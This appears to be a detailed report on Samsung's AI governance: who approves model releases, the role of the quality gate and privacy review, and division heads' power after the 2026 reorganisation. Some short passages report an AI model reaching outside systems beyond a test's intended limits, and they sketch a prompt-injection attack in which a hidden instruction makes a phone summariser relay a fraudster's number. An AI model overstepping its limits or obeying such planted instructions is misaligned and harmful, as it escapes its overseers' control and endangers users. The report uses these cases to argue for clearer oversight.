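Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026 and, unlike the two Seoul agreements, is binding law. Which of its duties fall on Samsung depends on how the Act classifies the company's models and products, and Samsung's AI ethics page doesn't mention the Act. The ethics principles that the Korean government adopted under Article 27 on 21 August 2026 don't add to those duties, because they are a voluntary code that doesn't replace any law, according to *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'* (2026). Ethics standards for particular fields are supposed to build on them, however, so they may reappear in guidelines for Samsung's industry. In explaining why it wrote new principles, the government cited a developer's disclosure that an AI model had gained access to outside systems beyond the intended limits of a performance test. Samsung's framework doesn't cover this kind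 of severe risk.

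## Who decides whether a Gauss or on-device model is released?

Samsung's main public accounts of its AI safety work don't identify anyone who must approve a Gauss or on-device model on safety grounds before release, or who can veto one. The AI Safety Framework, the AI ethics page and the 2026 sustainability report name no such person. Two managers who led AI teams in the phone business didn't name one in interviews in January 2024 and April 2026 either.

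This is only a gap in disclosure. Samsung sells phones with AI features, so somebody approves their launch, and an internal rule may require that person to consider the safety tests. A regulatory filing could identify the approver. But if a Galaxy AI feature went on sale with a known weakness, customers couldn't learn from these documents who had accepted the risk.

### One model's path to a phone

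Samsung lists text summarisation among the tasks its own models perform on the device. Suppose, for example, that developers want a new model that summarises long messages on a Galaxy phone.

The AI Safety Framework starts after somebody has decided that Samsung needs the model. Its first steps run from specifying the data to registering it. If the text contains private messages, somebody must decide whether to remove them or reject the whole dataset, but Samsung doesn't say who.

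Each model goes through the four phases of testing. For example, testers might find that a stranger can hide an instruction in a long message so that the user gets a summary with a fraudster's number to call. The testers would report this, the development team would choose a fix, and the evaluation team would plan a re-test.

The laboratory that built the summariser presumably hands it to the Mobile eXperience (MX) Business, whose engineers put it into an app, and the phone goes through quality checks before mass production. Samsung does not describe a step between the last safety test and the launch where someone reads the results and decides whether to release the model.

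In the table, "documented" means that Samsung has said who acts, and "inferred" means that the answer is a reasonable guess from its publications.

| Decision about the summariser | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build it | Probably the MX Business, with the laboratory | Inferred |
| Whether to reject a dataset | Not stated | Undisclosed |
| Which threats to plan for | Internal reviewers with the developers | Documented |
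| Which benchmarks and reference models to use | Probably the evaluation team | Inferred |
| Whether a test result is good enough | Not stated | Undisclosed |
| Which fix to apply | Development team | Documented |
| How to plan the re-test | Evaluation team | Documented |
| Whether the fix has worked | Probably the evaluation team | Inferred |
| Who prevails if the two teams disagree | Not stated | Undisclosed |
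| Whether the phone meets its quality standards | Dedicated quality teams lead the checks | Documented |
| Whether the model is safe enough to launch | Not stated | Undisclosed |
| Whether to withdraw it after launch | Not stated | Undisclosed |

For the model itself, the documented decisions are about how to test and repair it. The decisions that could stop it are all undisclosed.

The same question applies to updates released after the phone goes on sale. According to Samsung Research's *Samsung R&D Institute Japan Special Interview Report*, Galaxy AI's interpreter gets its on-device language modules as packs from the Galaxy Store, and developers regularly upload newer versions. If Samsung updates the summariser in the same way, a version that nobody had tested at launch could reach phones months later. The framework provides for periodic evaluation, but Samsung doesn't say whether each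 new version needs a review before customers can download it.

The interpreter also depends on work from several laboratories. A Samsung institute in Beijing developed the interpreter's Japanese speech recognition until March 2024, when the work moved to Japan. The Japanese institute and head office jointly develop the translation and the synthetic voice. Whoever approves such a feature would need test results for each of the three parts and for the three combined.

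### If the developers and testers disagree

Samsung's development team considers the possible fixes and "adopts the most appropriate one". The evaluation team plans the reassessment. This division is sensible because developers know what they can change, while testers are better placed to judge whether the change was enough. But the framework doesn't specify who decides if the teams disagree.

In the hidden-instruction example, the developers might add a filter that blocks the ten attack messages in the testers' report. The testers might want the model retrained, because they expect a reworded message to get past the filter. If retraining takes six weeks and the launch is in four, the developers have a strong reason to prefer the filter, and the framework lets them choose it. The testers can respond with a harder re-test, but Samsung's published process gives no next step if the filter fails.

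The developers might try something else, or the two teams might take the dispute to their managers. The AI Strategy Team could also settle it, since that team manages the safety processes with other departments, but its role doesn't necessarily include ruling on the results. The framework also mentions an operational team that monitors how Samsung carries it out. That team could check that a re-test took place, but Samsung doesn't say that the team can delay a launch until the model passes.

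It isn't clear whether the re-test has to come before launch. Samsung puts it in a phase called "Operation & Maintenance", which sounds like the period after release, but one of the possible fixes is choosing a safer model "to deploy", which makes more sense before release. If a re-test can wait until after launch, Samsung could sell the phone with the weakness and fix it in an update. That may be acceptable for an occasional clumsy summary, but it would be a poor way to handle the fraudster's phone number.

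### Who could have the final say?

The **AI Governance Council** is the least likely to make this decision. Its stated work is support, education and oversight, and it passes important issues upward, so it probably doesn't have the final say on them. It could still have a lot of influence, for example by telling a team that it had skipped part of the process.

The **AI Strategy Committee** is a stronger candidate because a CEO chairs it, and a CEO can presumably stop almost any product in his own division. But Samsung says only that the council's important issues are "reported to and discussed by" this committee, without mentioning approval. The committee also seems badly suited to routine decisions, since the only published route to it is through the council. It may hear only a few difficult cases while others approve ordinary models.

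Janghyun Yoon, who heads Samsung Research and is chief technology officer of the Device eXperience (DX) Division, can presumably decide when a Gauss model is ready to leave the laboratory.

But Samsung also develops AI outside Samsung Research. The MX Business has its own Language AI Team, which rebuilt the voice assistant Bixby around a large language model. The team's head, Jisun Park, described the work in an interview with Samsung (2026). The old Bixby matched requests to preset scenarios, while the new one makes its own plans and uses the phone's functions to carry them out. An assistant that can act has more ways to cause harm than a summariser, so its approval matters more. Park said the team eventually beat its targets for Korean-language performance, but didn't mention a safety target or anyone outside the team who had to approve the launch.

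The head of the Business that sells the product is the most likely person to approve an ordinary launch. For a Galaxy phone that is Tae-moon Roh, who is also head of the DX Division and one of the two CEOs. A safety approval could be part of his launch decision, or Samsung could require a separate one from somebody else. Roh has a public target to meet. *Galaxy AI will be available on 800 million devices* (Farooqui, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he confirmed the goal of 800 million Galaxy AI devices by the end of the year. A separate safety approval would be useful because the person responsible for a launch has good reasons to go ahead with it.

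The **Quality Innovation Committee** has the clearest authority over products, but Samsung hasn't said whether that extends to AI safety.

### Is AI safety part of the quality gate?

Vice Chairman Jong-hee Han, then a CEO, was the first head of the Quality Innovation Committee. A company official said the committee was meant to put quality directly under CEO oversight, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Back to the Best Samsung Electronics"... Establishment of Quality Innovation Committee*.

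The heads of each Business's development, manufacturing and customer satisfaction teams attend its monthly meetings alongside the CEO and the Business heads, according to Samsung's *Governance and Risk Management*. The meetings therefore bring together the people who could delay a phone. The agenda includes "quality risks for new models", where "models" means products such as phones or washing machines, not AI models.

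In 2025, Samsung also introduced a company-wide gate with three stages, each led by dedicated teams. Samsung's *Activities to Ensure Product Safety and Quality* describes them as follows:

1. Before development, teams review designs and give quality approvals to limit the risks of new technologies.
2. During commercialisation, they physically analyse key components and inspect the suppliers that make them.
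3. At the mass production stage, they check whether the manufacturing process and the finished goods meet their quality targets.

Samsung approves production only once a product meets the required quality standards, and it says that only products that meet all its evaluation criteria reach the market. Its AI documents lack a firm rule like this, under which a product that fails is held back.

The quality gate arguably covers AI safety. Its evaluation criteria include "performance, reliability, safety, and other factors", which is broad enough to include AI safety. New functions, such as a summariser, go through real-world tests. Samsung's 2026 sustainability report also describes AI governance as a management system for every stage from product planning to disposal, so teams that followed it would go through the same stages as the quality gate.

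The evidence against this is stronger, though still indirect. Samsung's explanations of product safety cover fires, batteries, chargers and harsh conditions. Its accounts of the gate don't mention biased answers, harmful content, the AI Red Team or the evaluation team's reports. The sustainability report covers AI ethics and product quality in consecutive chapters, but it describes no case where a result from one affects a decision in the other.

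A summariser that crashed the phone would probably fail the quality gate, but one that repeated a fraudster's instruction might pass unless Samsung counts the AI testers' findings among its quality criteria. Samsung could make clear that they count by adopting a rule that no product enters mass production while a serious finding from the AI evaluation team remains open. The testers' findings could then hold up production without Samsung needing another committee.

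Even with that rule, the gate would miss some releases, because Samsung can send new AI software to phones it has already sold. The new Bixby launched on 31 March 2026, and Samsung is extending it to more products in phases. If some of those products are already in people's homes, Samsung can't block the release to them by withholding production. Halting production is also one of its emergency measures for quality problems, but that wouldn't remove a faulty summariser from phones already sold. Someone would have to disable the feature or issue an update, and Samsung hasn't said who can order this on AI safety grounds.

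The quality system may still help after launch. The committee reviews the early quality of products on the market, and quality teams report problems to management immediately. Employees can also raise concerns through the Quality Management Advocate system. A tester who lost the argument over the filter might use it, if the people who run it treat a manipulated summary as a quality problem.

### How privacy review differs

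Samsung is much clearer about who is responsible for privacy. The head of the Global Privacy Team is the chief privacy officer. Each Business has its own privacy officers, who carry out audits and training, and the regional headquarters also have privacy officers.

Developers can also ask for a review through Samsung's Privacy Legal Management System, which the company uses to examine products and services from planning to discontinuation. The 8,897 consultations in 2025 came through this system, about 24 a day. If the team behind the summariser wanted to send some messages to a server, it could ask there whether that was allowed. Outsiders know which executive is responsible for the answer.

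The number of cases shows that the system is busy, but it reveals little about the reviewers' power. Samsung describes the cases as consultations and doesn't report how many concerned AI, how many led to a change or whether any stopped a launch. A chief privacy officer is responsible for privacy, and reviews are regular, but Samsung doesn't say that the officer can veto a product.

Privacy review also covers only some of the possible failures. It should catch a summariser that uploads messages without permission, but a summary that changes the dose in a doctor's message could hurt someone without breaking any privacy rule. Samsung does not name an executive responsible for that kind of failure or report how many such cases it has reviewed.

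### Gauss as a tool for employees

When Samsung gives its own staff a Gauss model, the production gate doesn't apply because there is no phone to manufacture. The AI Safety Framework may not apply to the larger Gauss models in the cloud either. The main dangers are also different. A coding assistant might introduce a security flaw into Samsung's software, or a chat service might show one team's confidential plans to another.

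Samsung hasn't named the person who approved its programming assistant code.i or the Gauss Portal for staff use. The chief technology officer of the DX Division is a plausible guess, since his laboratory builds the models and many of the division's programmers use them. The Information Security Center would also have an obvious interest in the decision.

Samsung can stop employees from using an AI tool. In 2023 it banned outside services after staff reportedly entered sensitive data into ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *Samsung has a large language model too and it's called Gauss*. The ban protected Samsung's own secrets, which are a stronger motive for a company than most safety problems. It also left employees wanting a replacement, and Gauss2 was partly meant to meet their demand for ChatGPT (Nam, 2024, *Samsung Electronics unveils generative AI Gauss2 to assist employees*). Whoever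 approved Gauss2 was therefore probably under some pressure to say yes.

Samsung partly disclosed how it chose ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude for DX employees in June 2026. It picked the three services based on a pilot in which about 2,500 employees helped assess the candidates' effectiveness (Herald Business, *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*). Roh spoke publicly for the decision. Samsung didn't say who reviewed the services for safety or security, although it planned a security framework and separate rules for different roles.

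The Samsung group also plans an AI unit in every affiliate to manage data and AI models, among other tasks. At Samsung Electronics, such a unit could take over approving workplace models, or it could just help departments use them. Its role will remain unclear until Samsung publishes the unit's powers.

### Outside models such as Gemini

When Samsung uses an outside model such as Google's Gemini, the two companies divide the decisions. Google decides how to train Gemini, which safeguards to build in and when to release it. Samsung decides whether to put Gemini in a Galaxy feature, what information the feature may use and what extra checks to add. Google is mainly at fault if Gemini gives dangerous advice to everyone who uses it, while Samsung is at fault if a Galaxy feature gives Gemini a user's private notes without good reason.

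Just after the Galaxy S24 launched, YJ Kim, then head of the MX Business's AI team, described the protections Samsung had added to Wong (2024), in *Galaxy AI*. Samsung put watermarks on pictures edited with Google's Imagen 2 so that people could recognise them as AI-generated. Kim said Samsung had also designed filters to check its AI's output for problems such as obscene or violent language. He called AI safety the company's first priority but didn't say who decided that these measures were sufficient.

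Samsung has fewer ways to fix an outside model, since it can't retrain Gemini. It could ask Google for a change, add a filter, switch to another model, or limit or drop the feature. Switching may become easier. The hidden test menu that Gizchina described suggests that Samsung may be comparing Gauss 4 with Google's models for the same tasks. The menu doesn't show who will choose between them or whether safety results will affect the choice.

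It is also unclear whether Samsung's Red Team tests outside models. In the framework, Samsung promises a safety assessment for "each AI model", but says its red teaming looks for threats in "our AI models". The second phrase may exclude Gemini. If so, Google could test Gemini in general and Samsung could test its own app without anyone red-teaming the two together.

The maker of a cloud model can change it without updating the software on the phone, so a feature that Samsung approved in January could behave differently in June. Samsung could require Google to announce such changes, and could then repeat its own tests each time. The two companies' contracts may already cover this, but Samsung doesn't describe such a rule in its framework.

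Samsung's customer terms don't identify the manager responsible for judging an AI feature fit to release. In a September 2025 notice, Samsung declined to guarantee that the output of AI features was accurate, complete or reliable, and said different terms might apply to third-party features. This wording may limit what a customer can claim after a bad summary.

### How OpenAI names its decision-maker

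OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is an example of a published policy on who decides whether a model is released. Its tests would be a poor template for Samsung because they address severe risks from models far more capable than a phone's summariser, but its division of authority would be easier to copy.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company reviews reports on a model, including one on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group judges how much risk remains and recommends to OpenAI's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

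Under this arrangement, OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisers, and it has commercial reasons to release a model. "Leadership" is also vaguer than a job title. Still, if OpenAI deployed a model against the advisers' recommendation, outsiders would know who was responsible and which directors should have questioned the decision.

Samsung already has bodies that could play similar roles. The AI Governance Council could recommend, the AI Strategy Committee could decide, and the board's Sustainability Committee could oversee the decision. Sending every update of a summariser to a CEO would be excessive, so a named manager could approve routine models and the committee could handle riskier ones, such as an agent that can send messages or spend money. For this to work as a sign-off, Samsung would have to state who may refuse a release and what happens to the launch date if they do.

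## What power do division and business heads have over AI safety review?

Samsung hasn't published any rule that gives division or business heads a vote in AI safety review, but the heads probably have a lot of influence over it. The AI Strategy Team works through groups inside the Businesses, the laboratory that builds Gauss belongs to the DX Division, and the two division heads are also the company's two CEOs. Until November 2026, each CEO also ran a large Business. Samsung has ended that arrangement, so the head of the phone business now has a superior in management who can overrule him.

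### The AI Strategy Groups

In its 2026 sustainability report, Samsung says the AI Strategy Team plans AI strategy and governance with "AI Strategy Groups in each Business". Samsung has eight Businesses, so there should be at least eight groups, including one for network equipment and one for contract chipmaking.

Such groups can make central rules workable, because a small central team couldn't follow every television, phone and washing machine. If the AI Strategy Team required an assistant to ask the user before sending a message, the group in the MX Business would know which Galaxy features the rule affected and when they were due to launch.

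The groups' independence depends on whom they report to, which Samsung doesn't say. A group that reported to the AI Strategy Team could raise a problem even if the head of its Business wanted to keep the launch date. If it reported to the Business head instead, it would need that person's support, because he or she would control its budget and its leader's career. Reporting to the Business head seems more likely, since the groups are part of the Businesses and Samsung describes their work with the central team as collaboration.

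The duties of the AI Strategy Groups are also unclear. Samsung says privacy officers in the Businesses carry out audits and training, but the only duty it mentions for the groups is joint planning. The AI Strategy Team checks how the plans work in practice. It might examine products itself, or it might simply ask the groups, in which case each Business would largely be reporting on itself.

### The division councils

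Roh, who heads the DX Division, also leads its Sustainability Council, and Jun, who heads the DS Division, leads its ESG (environmental, social and governance) Management Council. In both councils, managers review sustainability matters with the staff responsible. The company's governance chart places the AI Governance Council below both division councils, which report to the board only as needed.

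If that position reflects a reporting line, a division head can decide which safety findings reach the board. For example, if the AI Governance Council found that a Galaxy feature sometimes revealed private messages, Roh could decide whether to tell the independent directors, even though his own division sells the phone.

But the chart may only group related bodies together. It assigns the environmental councils to one division or the other, while the five councils for social issues, including the AI Governance Council, have no division label. A company-wide body would fit awkwardly under two division councils. Samsung also says that both division councils oversee the issues that the Supply Chain Sustainability Committee handles, but it doesn't say the same about AI.

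The division heads therefore most likely hear about AI issues that affect their own products but do not formally supervise the AI Governance Council. According to the chart, management seems to hold these discussions at least once every six months. That may be often enough for policy, but it is far too infrequent for reviewing each new model.

### The appointments of 20 November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Samsung announced six senior appointments. Both CEOs kept their divisions but gave up their Businesses:

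| Post | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CEO and head of the DX Division | Tae-moon Roh | Tae-moon Roh |
| Head of MX, the phone business | Tae-moon Roh | Won-joon Choi |
| Head of the robotics office | Tae-moon Roh | Tae-moon Roh |
| CEO and head of the DS Division | Young-hyun Jun | Young-hyun Jun |
| Head of Memory | Young-hyun Jun | Sang-joon Hwang |

The other two appointments were also in the chip division. Sang-yeon Cho became head of System LSI, which designs phone processors and other chips, and Jong-myung Lee became the division's chief technology officer.

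Samsung said it wanted Jun to focus on strengthening future businesses such as Foundry, and Roh to prepare new ones such as robots. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 전영현·박학규·노태문 유임…사장 승진 3명 모두 반도체[종합]* interprets this to mean that the business heads are responsible for the core businesses, while the division heads handle cooperation between them and longer-term growth.

Choi had been chief operating officer of the phone business since March 2025 and also ran its development office. Samsung expects him to lead innovation in foldable phones, on-device AI and wearables. On-device AI is the subject of the AI Safety Framework, so the person with a public mandate to advance these products is now also the most likely approver of their launch.

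### The phone business without a CEO at its head

Before the change, Roh could approve a Galaxy phone as head of MX, and he would also have heard any objection to it as head of the division. If he also chaired the AI Strategy Committee (called the AI Strategy Council in the English sustainability report), he would have heard the objection there too. The board was the only body that clearly had the power to overrule him.

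A tester who thinks Choi is wrong to launch a feature can now, in principle, take the matter to Roh, who has the authority to delay the phone and no longer answers directly for the phone business's results. This is an improvement, though Samsung presented the appointments as a business decision and didn't mention safety.

The separation is incomplete, however. Roh still heads the division that sells the phones and still has to meet his public target for Galaxy AI devices. He also oversaw the development of products that Choi will now sell, so he may find it hard to judge any weaknesses in them impartially. If Roh spends most of his time on robots, Choi may make more decisions alone.

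The head of the phone business also no longer has a seat on the board. At the end of March 2026, the three directors from management were Jun, Roh and Yong Kwan Kim. Shareholders elect Samsung's directors, so Choi's new post doesn't by itself make him one. Independent directors who want to question the person in charge of Galaxy phones will have to invite Choi or rely on what Roh tells them.

The two CEOs make some decisions together on the board's Management Committee, whose only other member is Kim. The committee decides by majority vote on matters such as major business strategies and technology partnerships, but Samsung's *Management Committee* doesn't include AI safety in its list of these matters. The committee's 2025 agendas consist mostly of investments, especially in memory chips, along with items such as leases and executive pay. The committee could settle an AI dispute that involved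 both divisions, but nothing published suggests it has.

Roh's old combination of roles has also reappeared in robotics. Samsung created its robotics office directly under the CEO in July 2026, and Roh runs it. Testers who thought a robot's control model was unsafe would be in the same position as Galaxy testers before November, because the head of the unit would also be the head of the division and a CEO.

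The stakes are arguably higher, since a faulty robot can injure someone. Samsung plans to show a humanoid robot in Las Vegas in January 2027, according to *삼성전자 DX 인사 키워드는 '체질전환'…로봇·AI 인재 전진 배치* (박, 2026).

### The reorganisation that followed

Samsung settled the new structure of both divisions on 26 November, and the DX Division's took effect on 1 December. Several changes moved AI development closer to senior managers:

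- MX gained a Home AI team that reports directly to Choi, as 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 DX의 체질전환…M&A로 성장, 프리미엄폰으로 수익*, reported.
- The chief technology officer gained a Health AI Group, which will develop early technology for products such as watches and rings.
- Samsung Research abolished its laboratories and reorganised its researchers into groups, including one for physical AI, which controls robots, and one for agentic AI, which plans tasks and uses tools to carry them out.

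김 and 임 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성전자, CTO 직속 헬스AI그룹 신설…로봇·AI 선행연구도 재편*, report the last two changes and name the groups' leaders. Kyung-hoon Lee runs the agentic AI group, so outsiders can now identify a manager responsible for research on one of the riskier kinds of AI, but they still can't identify who reviews that work for safety.

The chip division similarly abolished the post of head of memory development and put the main development offices directly under Hwang, according to *삼성전자, 메모리 개발체제 일원화…시스템LSI '전략마케팅실' 부활* (박, 2026). Removing a layer of management speeds up decisions but leaves one fewer manager who might question them.

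None of these accounts mentions the AI Strategy Team, the AI Strategy Groups or the AI Red Team. The simplest explanation is that they continue as before, since journalists tend to report new units rather than unchanged ones. But Samsung also shrank overlapping units and closed some smaller ones inside the Businesses, so it could have merged an AI Strategy Group into another department without anyone reporting it. Next year's sustainability report should make this clearer.

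The Home AI team shows why the Businesses need a common reviewer. Samsung's SmartThings service already lets a phone control televisions, refrigerators and air conditioners made by other Businesses. Suppose an agent on a Galaxy phone misunderstood a request and turned off the air conditioning in an elderly person's home during a heatwave. Choi's Business would be responsible for the agent and the Digital Appliances Business for the air conditioner. Each could have tested its own part properly without testing how the two worked together.

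Roh is the lowest-ranking manager with authority over both Businesses. A central body such as the AI Governance Council could also require a joint test if it had the power to.

### Can Samsung Research review its own models?

Samsung Research develops Gauss, has a seat on the AI Governance Council and belongs to the division that sells most of Samsung's consumer AI. It needs to take part in any review because its staff know how the models work. But if the council discussed a serious weakness in Gauss, one member would represent the developers.

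The other known members only partly make up for this. The AI Strategy Team has its own plans to defend. The Compliance Team is the only one of the three named departments that neither builds AI nor plans its use, but its expertise is mainly legal, so it would probably depend on Samsung Research to explain how serious a technical problem was.

The November appointments help with disputes in which Samsung Research thinks a model isn't ready and MX wants to launch it anyway. Such a dispute would presumably go to the head of the DX Division. Until November, Roh held that post and also headed MX, so he would have been judging a dispute in which he was a party. He can now weigh the laboratory's view against Choi's.

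They don't help if the laboratory and the phone business agree and the objection comes from elsewhere. For example, the Compliance Team might object to a feature that both units of the DX Division wanted to release. Jun, the other CEO, would be a neutral judge, but he runs a different division, which Samsung operates independently of DX. The Compliance Team's best option would be its own route to the board.

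The evaluation team would be more independent if it reported to someone outside the DX Division, such as the Chief Compliance Officer. The testers could still work beside the developers every day, but the developers' superiors wouldn't decide the testers' promotions. Samsung hasn't disclosed where the evaluation team belongs, so it may already do this.

### What executives are rewarded for

Samsung tailors the sustainability measures for executives to each executive's responsibilities. Its examples don't include AI safety; they are regulatory compliance, product accessibility, cutting greenhouse gas emissions, switching to renewable energy and developing energy-efficient products.

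The list isn't complete, so some executives may have an AI safety target that Samsung hasn't mentioned. "Regulatory compliance" could also include obeying AI laws. But a lawful feature can still give users dangerous advice, and an executive with only a legal target would have little reason to delay its release.

Samsung has made other kinds of safety and ethics part of its managers' targets. In April 2025 it made serious workplace accidents and lost-time injuries key performance indicators. Executives and staff in the departments responsible for supply chain work have targets for audits, improvements and disclosure, and their salaries and bonuses depend partly on meeting them. Samsung could set similar targets for AI.

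It would need to choose the measure carefully, because a target for fewer safety problems could encourage managers to test less or describe problems as minor. A better measure might be the share of serious findings that developers fix before launch, as long as someone outside the Business decides which findings are serious.

Promotions provide some weaker evidence. Samsung promoted 131 executives on 24 November 2026, 61 of them in the DX Division. 박 describes the achievements of several people who work on AI and data:

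- Jae-hoon Lee of Samsung Research, at 38 the division's youngest new executive, helped secure high-quality training data and improve AI models' performance.
- Yoon-kyung Lee, head of the Big Data Center, reorganised company data so that AI could use it.
- Two robotics specialists worked on humanoid robots' hardware and movement.

Good training data can make a model safer as well as more capable, but the achievements in the article don't include finding a dangerous fault or stopping a bad launch. The article covers only some of the promotions, so it shows at most which achievements drew attention.

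### The case for a powerful division head

A CEO who heads a division can enforce a safety decision quickly, which is a serious argument for leaving the power with him. If the Red Team found that strangers could take over a Galaxy assistant, Roh could on the same day order MX to disable the feature, Samsung Research to retrain the model and the other Businesses to check their products. A central council without its own engineers would have to persuade each unit to act.

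Samsung's divisions operate independently, so managers in the DX Division have more reason to follow the division's head than to follow an advisory council. Giving a weak central body the final say could therefore make review less effective, even if it looked more independent.

However, the same authority lets a division head overrule the testers just as quickly, and outsiders might never hear about it. The argument supports letting him stop a release on his own, but not letting him approve one against the testers' advice without recording the decision. Samsung could keep the speed and reduce the risk by requiring him to tell the board's Sustainability Committee whenever he overrules the testers. The independent directors wouldn't need to approve each phone, but they would know which risks management had accepted.

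### ChatGPT at work, from ban to general use

Samsung's rules on staff use of AI show how much freedom its divisions have. According to press reports from spring 2023, the chip division allowed employees to use ChatGPT, and within weeks some of them had pasted in source code and the contents of a meeting. This put the text on an outside company's servers, where Samsung couldn't control it. Samsung then banned outside AI services, though the ban is more certain than the details of what led to it.

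It is unclear who banned ChatGPT at Samsung. Korea Daily wrote that some divisions had banned it, while The Decoder described a ban by Samsung. Both could be right if the divisions acted first and the company followed.

The chip division had particular reasons to be strict. South Korean law protects some of its technology as a national asset, and the division signs confidentiality agreements with corporate customers. Samsung has executives who review the security of this technology, and a filter that stops employees from forwarding outsiders emails that contain customers' information. The filter can't stop someone from pasting the same information into a chatbot, so the division needed a separate rule for AI.

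The opposite decision, in June 2026, began at the top of the Samsung group. In his New Year message, Executive Chairman Lee Jae-yong had called for AI in every part of the business, from research to marketing. On 9 June the group announced that all its affiliates would introduce services such as Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude that month (장, 2026, *삼성, AI 대전환 시동…사장단 전체 'AI 집중교육'*). It also promised new security measures.

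Samsung Electronics wrote its own detailed rules to suit different jobs and departments. The DX Division opened the services to its staff before the chip division had set a date. Roh called the rollout a starting point for changing how people work and getting things done faster, according to *삼성전자, 12일부터 챗GPT·제미나이·클로드 도입...AX 본격화* (권, 2026).

The chairman's push meant that Samsung would use outside AI, but each division had some control over when and how. That is reasonable, because a leaked chip design and a leaked marketing plan do different amounts of harm. But division heads had to decide how much caution their staff needed while under pressure from above to adopt AI quickly.

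The training that followed was mainly about using AI. About 50 presidents of Samsung companies were to take a two-day course, and about 2,300 executives a longer one by 12 August. All other employees were to follow by the end of the year. The presidents had to present plans for redesigning their companies' work with AI. 장 doesn't mention any part of the course about deciding when not to use AI.

On 1 July Samsung also turned a team under its head of management support into a larger "AX/PI Center", as 박 (2026), in *[단독]삼성전자, AX팀 'AX/PI센터'로 격상…7월 미니 조직개편* reported. AX stands for applying AI throughout the company's work, and PI for process innovation. The chip division has a centre of the same name, which applies AI to chip design and manufacturing. Both centres' published task is to spread the use of AI, and it is unclear whether either can refuse a proposed use as unsafe.

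### AI agents in the factories

This system will face a harder test in factories than it does with office chatbots. Samsung Electronics (2026) announced on 1 March that it would convert all its manufacturing to "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030. Specialised agents will work on quality control, production and logistics, and the company is gradually introducing humanoid and other robots. Young-soo Lee, head of Global Technology Research, described a factory in which AI "independently executes optimal decisions".

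*삼성전자 전영현 "에이전틱 AI, 일하는 방식·조직문화 근본적으로 바꿀 것"* (황 and 박, 2026) reports that Samsung still had this goal in September. The plan covers every stage from receiving materials to shipping finished products.

A mistake by such an agent could damage equipment, let a faulty batch through or injure a worker. Samsung's quality checks examine finished products, so they might catch the faulty batch. But they might not reveal that the agent was at fault, or that it had taken a dangerous shortcut to make a good phone. Samsung plans to use AI to detect hazards in its factories, but that system could also fail.

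Samsung said it would present a "governance strategy for expanding AI autonomy", with safety mechanisms built in from the first design stage, at an invitation-only event for business customers. Samsung didn't say who would decide what an agent may do without asking a person, such as restarting a machine. Global Technology Research, the two AX/PI Centers, or the heads of the Businesses whose products the factories make could decide this.

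The answer may differ between a phone factory and a chip factory:

| Decision | Who set the direction | Who set the detailed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on outside AI services, 2023 | The company or individual divisions; accounts differ | Not stated |
| Use of outside AI services, June 2026 | The Samsung group, after its chairman called for wider use of AI | Samsung Electronics, with different timing in each division |
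| AI agents in factories by 2030 | Samsung Electronics | Not stated |

Neither Samsung's announcement of the factory plan nor 장's account of the June decision mentions the AI Governance Council. Samsung's ethics principles apply to employees who use AI as well as those who develop it, so the council would have good grounds to take part in both the plan and the decision.
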